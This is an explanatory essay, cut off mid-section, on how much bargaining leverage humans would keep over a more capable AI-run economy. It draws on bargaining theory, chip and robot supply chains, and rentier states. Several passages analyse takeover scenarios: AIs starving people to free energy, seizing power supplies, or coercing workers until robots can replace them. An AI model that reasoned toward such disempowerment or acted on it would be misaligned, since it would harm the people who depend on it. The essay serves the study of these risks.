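# How much leverage people would have over a more powerful AI-run society

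## What leverage means and how to assess it

Leverage is the ability to make another party treat you better because you can withhold something it needs or make it worse off. Workers have leverage over an employer who cannot replace them quickly, and a small country that controls a strait has some leverage over a large one whose ships pass through it. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask how much leverage people would keep over AI systems that took over most of the work and decisions in a modern economy.

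The AI-run society considered here is a population of AI systems that together run an economy and make its main decisions, whether or not they act as one. They operate the power stations, farms, factories and communication networks. They are far more capable than people and may want something that people do not. No such society exists today. Saying that AIs "want" something need not imply anything about inner experience. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats a population's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do. It is enough for the paper's argument that AI systems behave as though they had goals, and that these may not be the goals their developers meant to give them.

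An AI-run society could mistreat people in several ways, most of which don't involve killing anyone. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates domination, where AIs hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people can no longer secure food, shelter, company and other essentials of a decent life. He uses a third term, disenfranchisement, for humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. One can occur without another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say in civilisation's direction. So it matters what the leverage is meant to secure, because enough leverage to keep people fed may be far too little to preserve a veto.

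### Leverage, care and indifference

A tenant's rent may be low because the landlord doubts she could find anyone else to take the flat, because she is fond of him, or because she owns so many flats that she has never looked at what this one earns. He pays the same in each case, and may not know which reason applies until new applicants turn up, a stranger buys the building, or the landlord decides to turn the site into a car park.

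An AI-run society could treat people decently because it has to (leverage), because it wants to (care) or because it does not bother to harm them (indifference). Care, written α, is the weight an AI gives to human welfare for its own sake. It ranges from 0, where the AI gives human welfare no weight, to 1, where it values nothing else. In Mohseni's model, an AI with no care might still give people food or energy, but only in exchange for what they provide.

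An AI's indifference to people doesn't necessarily make them safe. Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni discusses, argues that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Bales similarly argues that very capable systems would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger, so they would have little reason to seek control over people. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials leaves them with less, even without hostility. Bales also notes that an AI with no use for people has lost one of its reasons not to hurt them.

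### Being needed and being able to hurt

A weaker party's leverage comes from supplying something the stronger party needs or from being able to damage it.

A planned strike at Samsung Electronics shows how being needed gives people leverage. In May 2026 more than 48,000 employees, nearly 40% of the company's Korean workforce, planned to stop work for 18 days. *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* (Liu and Seo, 2026) reports that most of them made memory chips, that Samsung is one of only three main producers, and that the boom in AI data centres had left these chips acutely short. Hours before the walkout, the company agreed to scrap a cap that had held bonuses to 50% of annual pay, and to put 10.5% of the chip division's profits into bonuses. The strike never took place. Reuters' *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal* reports that nearly 74% of those voting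 approved the deal. AFP's *Samsung workers approve bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026) puts the bonus at roughly $370,000 each for about 78,000 people.

Samsung employees who make phones and household electronics, businesses where profits had stagnated or fallen, received different rewards from the chip workers, and a smaller union went to court to block the agreement. Management stood to lose more if the chip workers stopped working, and nothing suggests that it liked them more than its other employees.

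Working in a vital industry does not by itself bring good terms, though. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?* that about a dozen workers at the American chipmaker Micron's plants in Taiwan walked out for a day in October 2026. Micron then reached a deal with one union, but the roughly 2,300 members of another voted overwhelmingly to reject it.

Dependence measures how much an AI-run society needs people. It is the share of output the society would lose if people stopped cooperating. Independence, θ, is the share it could maintain without them, so dependence is 1 − θ. If θ = 1, the society doesn't need people, so they would gain nothing by striking.

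Leverage can also come from the ability to do harm, as when strikers wreck the machines on their way out. The classic account is *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," he wrote, likening the threat of war between states to the threat of a strike in industry. He distinguished this power from brute force, which depends on being stronger than the opponent. Two sides may each be able to hurt the other, and one that would certainly lose a battle may still be able to inflict serious harm on the winner. His examples include the Jewish fighters in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British by strength but could cause enough pain to influence their decision. So an AI-run society's physical superiority would not by itself rule out human leverage.

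According to Schelling, the power to hurt works best when the party that has it holds it in reserve. The victim must know which behaviour will bring on the damage and which will avert it. The victim must also have something to lose, which is why, he observed, a driver cannot bluff an unmanned vehicle off the road. People can still threaten machines that have goals, because damage to their power supply or factories would leave them with less of whatever they pursue. The measure of this power is the retaliation cost, γ, which is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a share of the AI-run society's full output. The same explosion therefore gives a lower γ in a larger economy.

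### Power as a property of the relation

The sociologist Emerson (1962) gave a rule for leverage that rests on need in *Power-Dependence Relations*, where he wrote that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom, since someone who dominates one neighbour may be powerless against another.

On this account, B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A controls, and falls as it becomes easier or less expensive for B to get them elsewhere. Samsung depended heavily on its chip workers in 2026 because it badly wanted uninterrupted production and could not find tens of thousands of trained replacements in a week. Emerson also listed ways the weaker side can restore some balance. It can want less of what the stronger side offers, find another source for it, make its own contribution more valued, or close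 off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition.

By this rule, people's leverage over an AI-run society depends on how much the AIs rely on them, not on how intelligent the AIs are. A highly capable society that could not build its own chip factories would be exposed to whoever ran the ones it used. A much less capable society would avoid that exposure if it could build everything itself. Likewise, if AIs control the food and electricity, their power over people equals people's dependence on those supplies, which is very large.

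### The disagreement point and the pre-AI baseline

Suppose a supermarket opens at the edge of a village, undercuts the local shops until they close, and then raises its prices above what the shops used to charge. The villagers could drive forty minutes to the next town, but even at the new prices the supermarket is the better choice. Every purchase they make there is voluntary, and they are still worse off than before the supermarket came.

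Bargaining theory accounts for this with the disagreement point, which is what each side ends up with if they don't reach an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the "no agreement position". For the villagers, it is the forty-minute drive. The disagreement point differs from how well off they were before. For humanity, that earlier position is the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off people were before the AI-run society existed. Either side would refuse a bargain that left it worse off than its disagreement point, but people could accept one that left them worse off than the pre-AI baseline.

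Suppose human well-being was 100 before AI, and people would lose 60% of it if relations with the AI-run society broke down, because the AIs by then hold much of the land, energy and industry. That share is people's exposure, δ, and it puts their disagreement point at 40. If the AIs offer terms worth 55, people should accept, since 55 is better than 40. The AIs also prefer this agreement to a breakdown, because they keep people's cooperation while giving up little. The agreement is peaceful, but it leaves people 45 points worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni builds his case on this possibility, and points out that earlier work on human–AI bargaining mostly compared peace with war, a comparison in which almost any peace looks good.

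Philosophers of the social contract have disagreed about which benchmark is right. David Gauthier held that a rational person should refuse terms that leave him worse off than if the parties had never met. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, replies that the proper comparison is with what would happen if they failed to agree (the disagreement point). Both benchmarks are useful for judging leverage. The disagreement point helps predict which terms people would accept, and the pre-AI baseline shows whether those terms improve on life before AI. Mohseni does not claim that the baseline is the right standard, and an arrangement could meet it but fail a standard of fair division.

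### Low, moderate and high power

How much any of this helps depends on how powerful the AIs are. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, sorts AI systems into three levels. People can reliably control low-power systems however much the two sides' interests conflict, and the paper puts the AI of early 2026 at this level. Moderate-power systems have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an all-out fight. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to, and might neither need anything from people nor face any danger in attacking them.

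Most formal work on bargaining between people and AIs covers the moderate case. Salib and Goldstein say they limit themselves to it because law can do little about stronger AIs. In their basic model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Mutual peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than under mutual peace. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that a long run of profitable trade becomes worth more than winning a conflict.

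That argument requires people to be worth trading with, and it relies heavily on the damage they could do in a fight. With high-power AI, people may be neither worth trading with nor able to do much damage. The AI-run society described here is at or near the high end, so results from the moderate case do not automatically apply to it. But Salib and Goldstein allow that even a superintelligent system might not have high power if comparative advantage (the gain from leaving some work to a less able partner) kept people useful to it. We would therefore need to find out whether an AI-run society still needs people, rather than infer the answer from its intelligence.

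### Where opinions divide

Some writers expect that people will still be needed. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that because the total amount of AI is limited, most people could still find well-paid work even if AI did every task better, though he grants an exception if energy can be turned into more computing. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law instead, arguing that people can live on income from what they own if all parties accept the same legal order. Others think that AIs will prefer deals to war, since, as Bales observes, even the winner of a war suffers losses, and trading for what another party has often takes fewer resources than fighting for it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds that only the AIs' own values can protect people, and Mohseni reaches the same conclusion for the case where people have lost their leverage.

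The first three positions have more in common than their supporters tend to stress. Continued work for people requires that the AI-run society depend on them, and a preference for deals requires that fighting would harm it. Law requires someone to enforce it against the stronger party. Mohseni argues that if people can no longer do so, the enforcer is either another AI, whose values then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about how much the society would still depend on people and how much they could harm it by retaliating.

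The first question in assessing leverage is what an AI-run economy would still need from people. The second is which people control those things, because a need that many rival suppliers can meet gives none of them much bargaining power. The third is what people themselves would lose if supplies stopped, and the fourth is what damage they could threaten in return. With those four answers, one can estimate the terms people could expect, and then consider whether the terms would last as the AIs grew stronger. If they would not, the next question is what would protect people who have no leverage, and human treatment of gorillas and other wild animals offers a comparison to test. The final question is how people could keep their leverage and notice if they were losing it.

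## What an AI-run economy would still need from people

If everybody stopped working on farms tomorrow, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, output would fall by 100%, and people would starve, just as they would have a thousand years ago. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses this example in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to explain how to test an industry's reliance on people by asking how far output would fall if they all left. If the farm machines vanished instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. So knowing how much an industry's machines contribute doesn't tell us how well it would manage without people.

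Dependence, 1 − θ, is the fall in output when people leave. Cotra identifies three points an industry passes as its dependence falls. It reaches "adequacy" when machines left alone could produce something, however slowly and badly, so that θ rises above 0. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because dealing with them and feeding them takes more resources than their work contributes. Chess has passed that point, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong program.

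How much an AI-run economy depends on people also varies with how long they stay away. A data centre could probably run over a weekend with nobody in the building. Over several years its chips would wear out, and nobody would be making new ones. Given a few decades, AIs might learn to make them. The same economy could therefore depend little on people over a week, very heavily over five years and rather less over thirty. A threat to stop work for several years would be the strongest, provided the strikers could hold out that long.

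### The physical chain that keeps AI running

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a "self-sufficient" AI population, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. It would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build facilities to house the chips and power stations to run them, and maintain all of it. She thinks today's AI systems clearly can't do this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when they could. Lee bases much of his case on the jobs that people still do at each step.

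Mining is partly automated. In the iron mines of Western Australia, driverless lorries and trains have carried ore for years while operators watch from Perth. People still maintain the machinery and deal with whatever the software can't. Lee says that if the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. To replace the people on site, AIs would need robots that could do heavy repairs outdoors at every mine that mattered.

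In a chip factory, overhead carriers move the wafers between machines, and Lee assumes that machines already do most of the other routine work, but people keep the machines running. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them, and much of this knowledge is not in textbooks. Lee thinks that if the entire workforce disappeared and left its machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI companies badly want more chips, so they would benefit from training AI systems to do exactly this work. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

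Power stations need few people from hour to hour but many more when something wears out. Crews overhaul turbines, replace transformers and repair power lines after storms. Robots that can climb poles and work in cramped spaces could eventually do this work. AIs could also reduce the need for repairs by switching to solar panels and batteries, which have fewer moving parts than a gas plant.

Construction is probably the least automated link. Electricians, pipefitters and welders do work that changes from one site to the next, so a robot that works well on one site might fail on another. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that building one of Tesla's largest factories takes about 2,000 people. Large data centres take far more people to build than to run. A growing AI-run society would therefore need more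 human workers than one that stayed the same size.

Repairing a data centre means replacing failed processors, drives, cables and pumps. The work takes skill, but robots may take it over sooner than repairs at a mine or on a power line, because the building is clean, level and much the same from one aisle to the next. Engineers could also make the work easier for robots by designing racks whose parts slide out in a standard way.

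Waymo's taxis already run without a driver, but Lee expects it to take years before most taxis do. He recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Cargo ships still have crews, and self-driving lorries still need people to unload them.

Lee expects this pattern to spread, with companies automating 95% to 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest, because a simple robot bolted to the floor, with someone to bring it parts, costs less than a robot that can do everything. The percentage of tasks that machines perform can therefore greatly overstate how independent they are of people. If a link can't produce anything until a person has done the last 1% of the work, its θ is still 0. Since the links form a chain, AIs that ran five of them perfectly but couldn't run the sixth would eventually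 have no new chips.

### How many people, and for how long

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people falls over time. The difference between a million people and a thousand matters to her because an AI trying to seize power might manage to coerce or recruit a thousand.

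Even tens of millions of workers are only about 1% of humanity. They rely on farmers, doctors and teachers, so more people support AI indirectly. But most of the world's population could probably stop working without reducing an AI-run society's chip production.

If people stopped working altogether, today's AI systems could not run for long. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. Systems that can't make replacements could run no longer than that. The electricity would probably fail much earlier, since people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AIs could delay this by cutting off homes, shops and other industries, which would leave the data centres with most of the remaining fuel.

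AI Impacts concludes that an AI which killed everyone today would probably doom itself as well. It might avoid this by first testing whether it could do all the necessary work, but people would probably notice it practising semiconductor manufacturing. It might instead enslave or win over the workers it needed, though it would have to do so across many countries and trades. One commenter objected that the essay lists the obstacles without trying hard to solve them from the AI's side, and that there are obvious partial solutions. That objection seems fair, but the argument still gives such an AI a strong reason to keep skilled workers alive until it can replace them, though no reason to treat them well if they can't refuse.

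An AI-run economy might stop needing people's skills before it stops needing their manual labor. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at reasonable cost, although the AI would still need far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. It would need someone to work at a mine in Chile, for example, but almost anyone could do the job, so a striking miner would be much easier to replace than a Taiwanese process engineer is now.

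### How fast robots could take over

Factories have plenty of robots, but most repeat a task in a fixed place, and few could do the jobs just described. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

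Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates for work in places built for people. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. The federation counted about 7,000, including only full-size models for commercial and professional use, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). Growth continued in 2026, with the market-research firm Counterpoint counting more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

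Few humanoid robots do industrial work. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, when companies shipped 22,000. Entertainment took 33.6%, and research and the production of training data took 27%. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, or fewer than 4,000 robots between them. In December, Counterpoint described factory and warehouse projects as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* quotes the federation's secretary general as saying that carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant. The federation adds that many humanoids still need a person to steer them remotely. Remote steering changes where that person works but does little to reduce the economy's dependence on people.

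Robot production could rise quickly if the robots became useful. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, once robots can do most manual work. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gear units between a robot's motors and its joints. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought any. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would also take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, so for some time people would be needed to build the robots that would replace them. The study leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the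 first few waves.

If 50 million people keep AI going and each robot replaces one of them, making 10 million robots a year would replace them all in five years, provided none of the robots wore out. Lee doubts they would last. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. But a durable robot could work nights and weekends, so one might replace several people.

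Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects their software, which is improving fast. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines closer to biology. Lee suspects the hardware, especially hands, durability and repair costs, and notes that delivery robots worked well six years ago but haven't spread as he expected. In 2026, robot production is growing about as fast as Cotra would hope, but most of the robots are not yet doing the work Lee says they can't do, so the figures fit both views. A steady fall in repair costs would be useful evidence, as would factories keeping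 humanoids after the trials end.

### AI research

People's leverage looks much weaker over work that requires no physical labor. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, published an estimate of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no person involved. "Leads" is one step below the top and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with staff in more than 90% of the work, but it did not work entirely alone in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

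The index measures who does the work, while dependence is about what would happen if the staff left, so 26% shouldn't be read as θ = 0.26. Tasks that Claude leads still have a supervisor, and they may be useless without the tasks it doesn't lead. Cotra guessed in 2026 that AI research would stop within weeks if agents had to do all of it, though she wouldn't have been very surprised if they could already make slow progress. She expected them to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within a year after that. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which makes her schedule look cautious, if anything.

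Engineers at AI companies could lose their leverage well before electricians do. AIs that had taken over research could then design better robots, which could reduce the electricians' leverage too.

### Why a better producer may still buy from a worse one

Even if AIs could do every job more efficiently than people, they might still have a reason to hire people. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because she can earn $500 in the half-hour she saves.

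The same reasoning works for an AI and a person who can each design circuits or repair servers.

| | Designs in a day | Repairs in a day | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an AI can finish 100 designs or 10 repairs in a day, and a person can finish 2 of either. The AI is fifty times as productive at design and five times as productive at repair. If it needs two repairs a day and does them itself, it spends a fifth of the day on them and finishes 80 designs. If it gives the person 8 designs to do both repairs, it finishes 100 and keeps 92. The person ends the day with 8 designs instead of the 2 they could have made alone. Both gain if the AI gives the person more than 2 but fewer than 20 designs for the repairs.

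Economists call this comparative advantage. The person has it in repairs because they give up one design to do a repair, while the AI gives up ten. This advantage can grow as AI improves. If the AI learned to produce 1,000 designs a day and got no better at repairs, it would give up 100 designs for each repair it did, so it would trade up to 200 designs for the person's two repairs. If it improved tenfold at both, the maximum would stay at 20.

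Noah Smith built his 2024 case for well-paid human work on this idea. AIs can copy themselves, so they never run short of time as a lawyer does, but each copy needs hardware to run on. As long as computing is scarce, using it for one job means giving up another, and the more valuable its best uses become, the more reason there is to leave everything else to people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any person, but computing used to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. It might do better to hire people and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

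### When the worker costs too much to keep

The example so far leaves out the energy needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the AI uses 10 units of energy a day, so that each repair uses 1 unit. The person's food, heating and other needs take 5 units a day. Suppose also that energy is scarce and the AI can build as many machines as it can power.

The AI can now get its two repairs by spending 2 units on running itself or 5 units on supporting the person. With those 5 units, it could do five repairs or 50 designs itself. The trade is no longer worthwhile for the AI, even though the person works as well as before. The AI might still offer a wage of up to 2 units for the two repairs, but that would be too little to live on.

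Smith grants this exception. In Mohseni's summary, it could then be advantageous to starve people to make more AI. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and leave people with none.

The result is different if the AI is short of chips. It then has little use for the person's 5 units of energy, because it has no spare machines to run on them. The person's two repairs free a fifth of the AI's day, enough time for 20 designs. People need energy but not AI chips, so an AI in this position could pay them generously in food and electricity. Salib and Goldstein point out that this could last however intelligent the AI became, as long as it stayed short of something that people don't consume and could always do valuable work with a little more of it.

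In 2026, demand for chips is straining the manufacturers, and people still run the factories. Once AIs could make chips from sand, metal and electricity without human help, the shortage of chips would gradually turn into a shortage of electricity, materials and land, which people also need. This would weaken people's position because AIs would no longer need their work in the factories, and because feeding people would come closer to competing with running more AI.

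### Wages and the price of computing

Mohseni cites two economic studies, Pascual Restrepo's from 2025 and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's from 2024, in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces a worker once AI can do every task. As with the wage capped at 2 units of energy above, no employer would pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

Wages could still be high or low. If it took $500 worth of computing a day to replace a plumber, a plumber could earn nearly $500 a day. But if the AI in the example learned to do a repair with a tenth of the energy, the most energy it would give for two repairs would fall from 2 units to 0.2, and the person would still need 5.

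Several things could keep wages up. Mohseni allows that the economy might go on depending on people if new tasks for them keep appearing. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs may struggle for a long time with some delicate manual work that people do well and, more speculatively, that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain jobs. They also note that the most productive industries tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as farming and manufacturing did in the twentieth century, because their products become so cheap. If AI made most goods cheap, work that still needed slow human labour might take a growing share of spending. They think this is hard to predict, since it depends on how easily buyers could switch to the cheaper goods.

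People might also go on paying each other for work. Many would rather have a human nurse, teacher or musician, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. That could keep many people employed, but it would give them no leverage over AIs that didn't want their services. It would also depend on people keeping enough land and energy to feed these workers.

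### Ants and horses

People and AIs can talk to each other, which weakens a common reason for doubting that a superintelligent AI would bargain with us, namely that we don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work that we would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying sealant into cracks that no hand can reach. A colony of a million eats roughly two kilograms of food a day, which would cost a few dollars in sugar. We can't take this work by force, and we don't buy it because we can't tell the ants what we want or promise them sugar for doing it. If this is why we don't trade with ants, the comparison gives us no reason to expect AIs to ignore human offers.

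The argument is right that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade, but being able to talk isn't enough to sustain it. Talking ants hired to clean pipes would lose the work if a small robot could do it with fewer resources than it takes to feed the colony, or if a breeder could produce ants that ate less and asked for less. The original ants would then have nothing to sell at a price they could live on. People could be in a weaker position than the ants, because ants have skills that we lack, at least for now, while a sufficiently advanced AI might have every skill that people have.

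Horses understood what people wanted from them and did valuable work for thousands of years. Machines at first increased the demand for horses, which hauled the growing volume of railway goods to and from stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1915. Then lorries and cars replaced them on the roads, and tractors replaced them on farms. American farmers had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and more than 3 million in 1950. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained.

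A horse in 1950 could pull as hard as one in 1915, and most farmers could have found some use for it. But it ate even on days when it did no work, and at the peak, feeding horses and mules took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. A tractor needed fuel only when it ran, and it freed that land for other crops. Farmers stopped breeding draught horses when the animals' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Horse numbers later recovered to several million, mainly because people enjoy riding and racing them.

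Unlike horses, people can learn a new trade and own property. Learning a new trade helps only if there is still one in which a person costs less than a machine. Ownership could matter more, because someone with land or a power station has something to sell besides labour. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs might trade with people for such resources even if human labour were worthless to them, but only until the AIs owned the resources.

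People could still have some value to an AI-run economy without having enough to live on. Comparative advantage can guarantee that an AI would buy a person's work at some price, but not that the price would cover food and shelter. For people to live as well as at the pre-AI baseline, the economy would have to depend on them even more. If the person in the example owned the 5 units of energy they needed to live, the AI could gain at most 20 designs a day by hiring them, and 50 by acquiring the energy.

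## Which people would hold the leverage

The companies, governments, unions and individual workers that provide electricity and chips each bargain for themselves rather than for humanity as a whole. An AI-run society could therefore depend heavily on people and still have no reason to offer most of them good terms.

### Two regions and one customer

Imagine an AI-run society that needs a large supply of electricity from people and would lose half its output without that supply. Two regions, North and South, could each provide all of the electricity. People in both regions had a well-being of 100 before AI, and well-being falls to 40 in a region without a supply contract.

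North asks for terms that would bring its people back to 100. South, which will fall to 40 if it loses the contract, offers the same electricity for terms worth 90. North comes down to 80, South to 70, and so on. Each region gains by undercutting the other as long as the terms leave it above 40, so the bidding stops at 40. The society would lose half its output without the electricity, but the region that supplies it ends up no better off than the one that doesn't.

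Mohseni proves this for two or more identical groups. Each group names the terms it requires, an AI with no care for people buys from whichever asks least, and the others get their disagreement point. If the winner got more than that, a loser could have won by asking for slightly less than the winner did. So the winner also gets only its disagreement point, however vital the input is. The result is much the same if one group is more desperate than the other. If North would fall to 40 without a contract and South only to 55, North wins and gets at most 55, because South won't accept less than that. Both still end up far below 100.

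If North and South sell their electricity through one company, the society can't buy it from anyone else. It would then give up as much as half of its resources rather than lose half its output. This makes the electricity a chokepoint, an input that the society needs and can get from only one supplier or united group.

The proof assumes that a single group can meet the whole demand. If North could generate only 60% of the electricity, the society would have to get the other 40% from South, and both regions would have some leverage. Real suppliers often can't meet the whole demand alone. During the memory-chip shortage of 2026, for example, a customer who fell out with one maker could not simply switch to another. But spare capacity can appear within a few years, and an AI-run society that planned ahead would have good reason to pay for a second supplier before it needed one.

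Samsung's chip workers had leverage only because they bargained together. The company could have refused any one of them with little consequence. But people who win good terms don't necessarily share them, as Samsung's phone workers found.

### When a few people control the computing

Mohseni also computes an example in which an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AIs depend on, such as computing and its supply chain. The other 95% control nothing the AIs need. Even if the AIs don't care about the elite at all, it stays above the pre-AI baseline until the society's independence (θ) passes 0.92.

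Everyone else needs the AIs to care about them much sooner.

| Independence (θ) | Care the elite needs | Care everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The exact values of care depend on how the model measures each side's payoff, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the figures themselves. At an independence of 0.5, the gap comes from assuming that the elite has more than twice the bargaining power of everyone else and would lose 20% of its well-being if bargaining failed, while everyone else would lose 80%. When Mohseni gives everyone else the same bargaining power and potential loss as the elite, they also need no care at that level of independence.

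Both assumptions are plausible. Most workers can replace one another, which weakens their bargaining power, and most people own little they could live on if the AIs cut them off. But a population that kept its own farms and power stations would do better than the one in the example. The elite's small size probably also helps it hold out for so long, since restoring 5% of people to their old standard of living takes about a nineteenth of what the other 95% would need.

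Some proposals would keep AI under control by controlling chips and data centres. This could preserve human leverage for a long time, but the leverage would belong to whoever ran the data centres. Everyone else would depend on how those people chose to treat them.

### Why governments have looked after their citizens

Rulers are also a small group that controls a great deal, and many of them have treated ordinary people fairly well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this was partly because rulers needed citizens to pay taxes, work and fight wars. Governments had a reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted a motivated army. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police force, and they may refuse his orders.

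If that is right, governments that need their citizens less should also listen to them less. One way to check is to look at rentier states, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing what their people produce.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to estimate how well a country's reliance on oil predicted its democracy score five years later. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and measured reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports as a share of the economy. He allowed for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it was a rich OECD country, and anything that affected all countries in a particular year.

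By his estimate, a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait were in the mid-1990s would score 1.5 points lower because of that reliance. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many more people per dollar earned than oil or mining does, and most of the money goes to private sellers. This fits the idea that governments become less accountable when their income doesn't depend on their people's work.

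The damage was greatest in poor countries. Ross considered a country of twenty million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its income per person was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 if that income was $8,000.

Ross had less success explaining how oil hinders democracy. Governments that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who doubted that taxes had ever led to demands for democracy in the Middle East, though heavy taxes had led to revolts.

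A bigger doubt is that the oil-rich states may have been undemocratic for older reasons, and might have stayed so without oil. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this in 2011 with records going back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

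The dispute leaves it uncertain how large the effect is, and perhaps whether it exists. If Ross and Andersen are right, how much oil a country has matters less than whether its rulers collect the money. AI could have a similar effect in a country whose government was funded by the profits of AI companies, but not in one where those profits went abroad.

### Votes won by the threat of revolt

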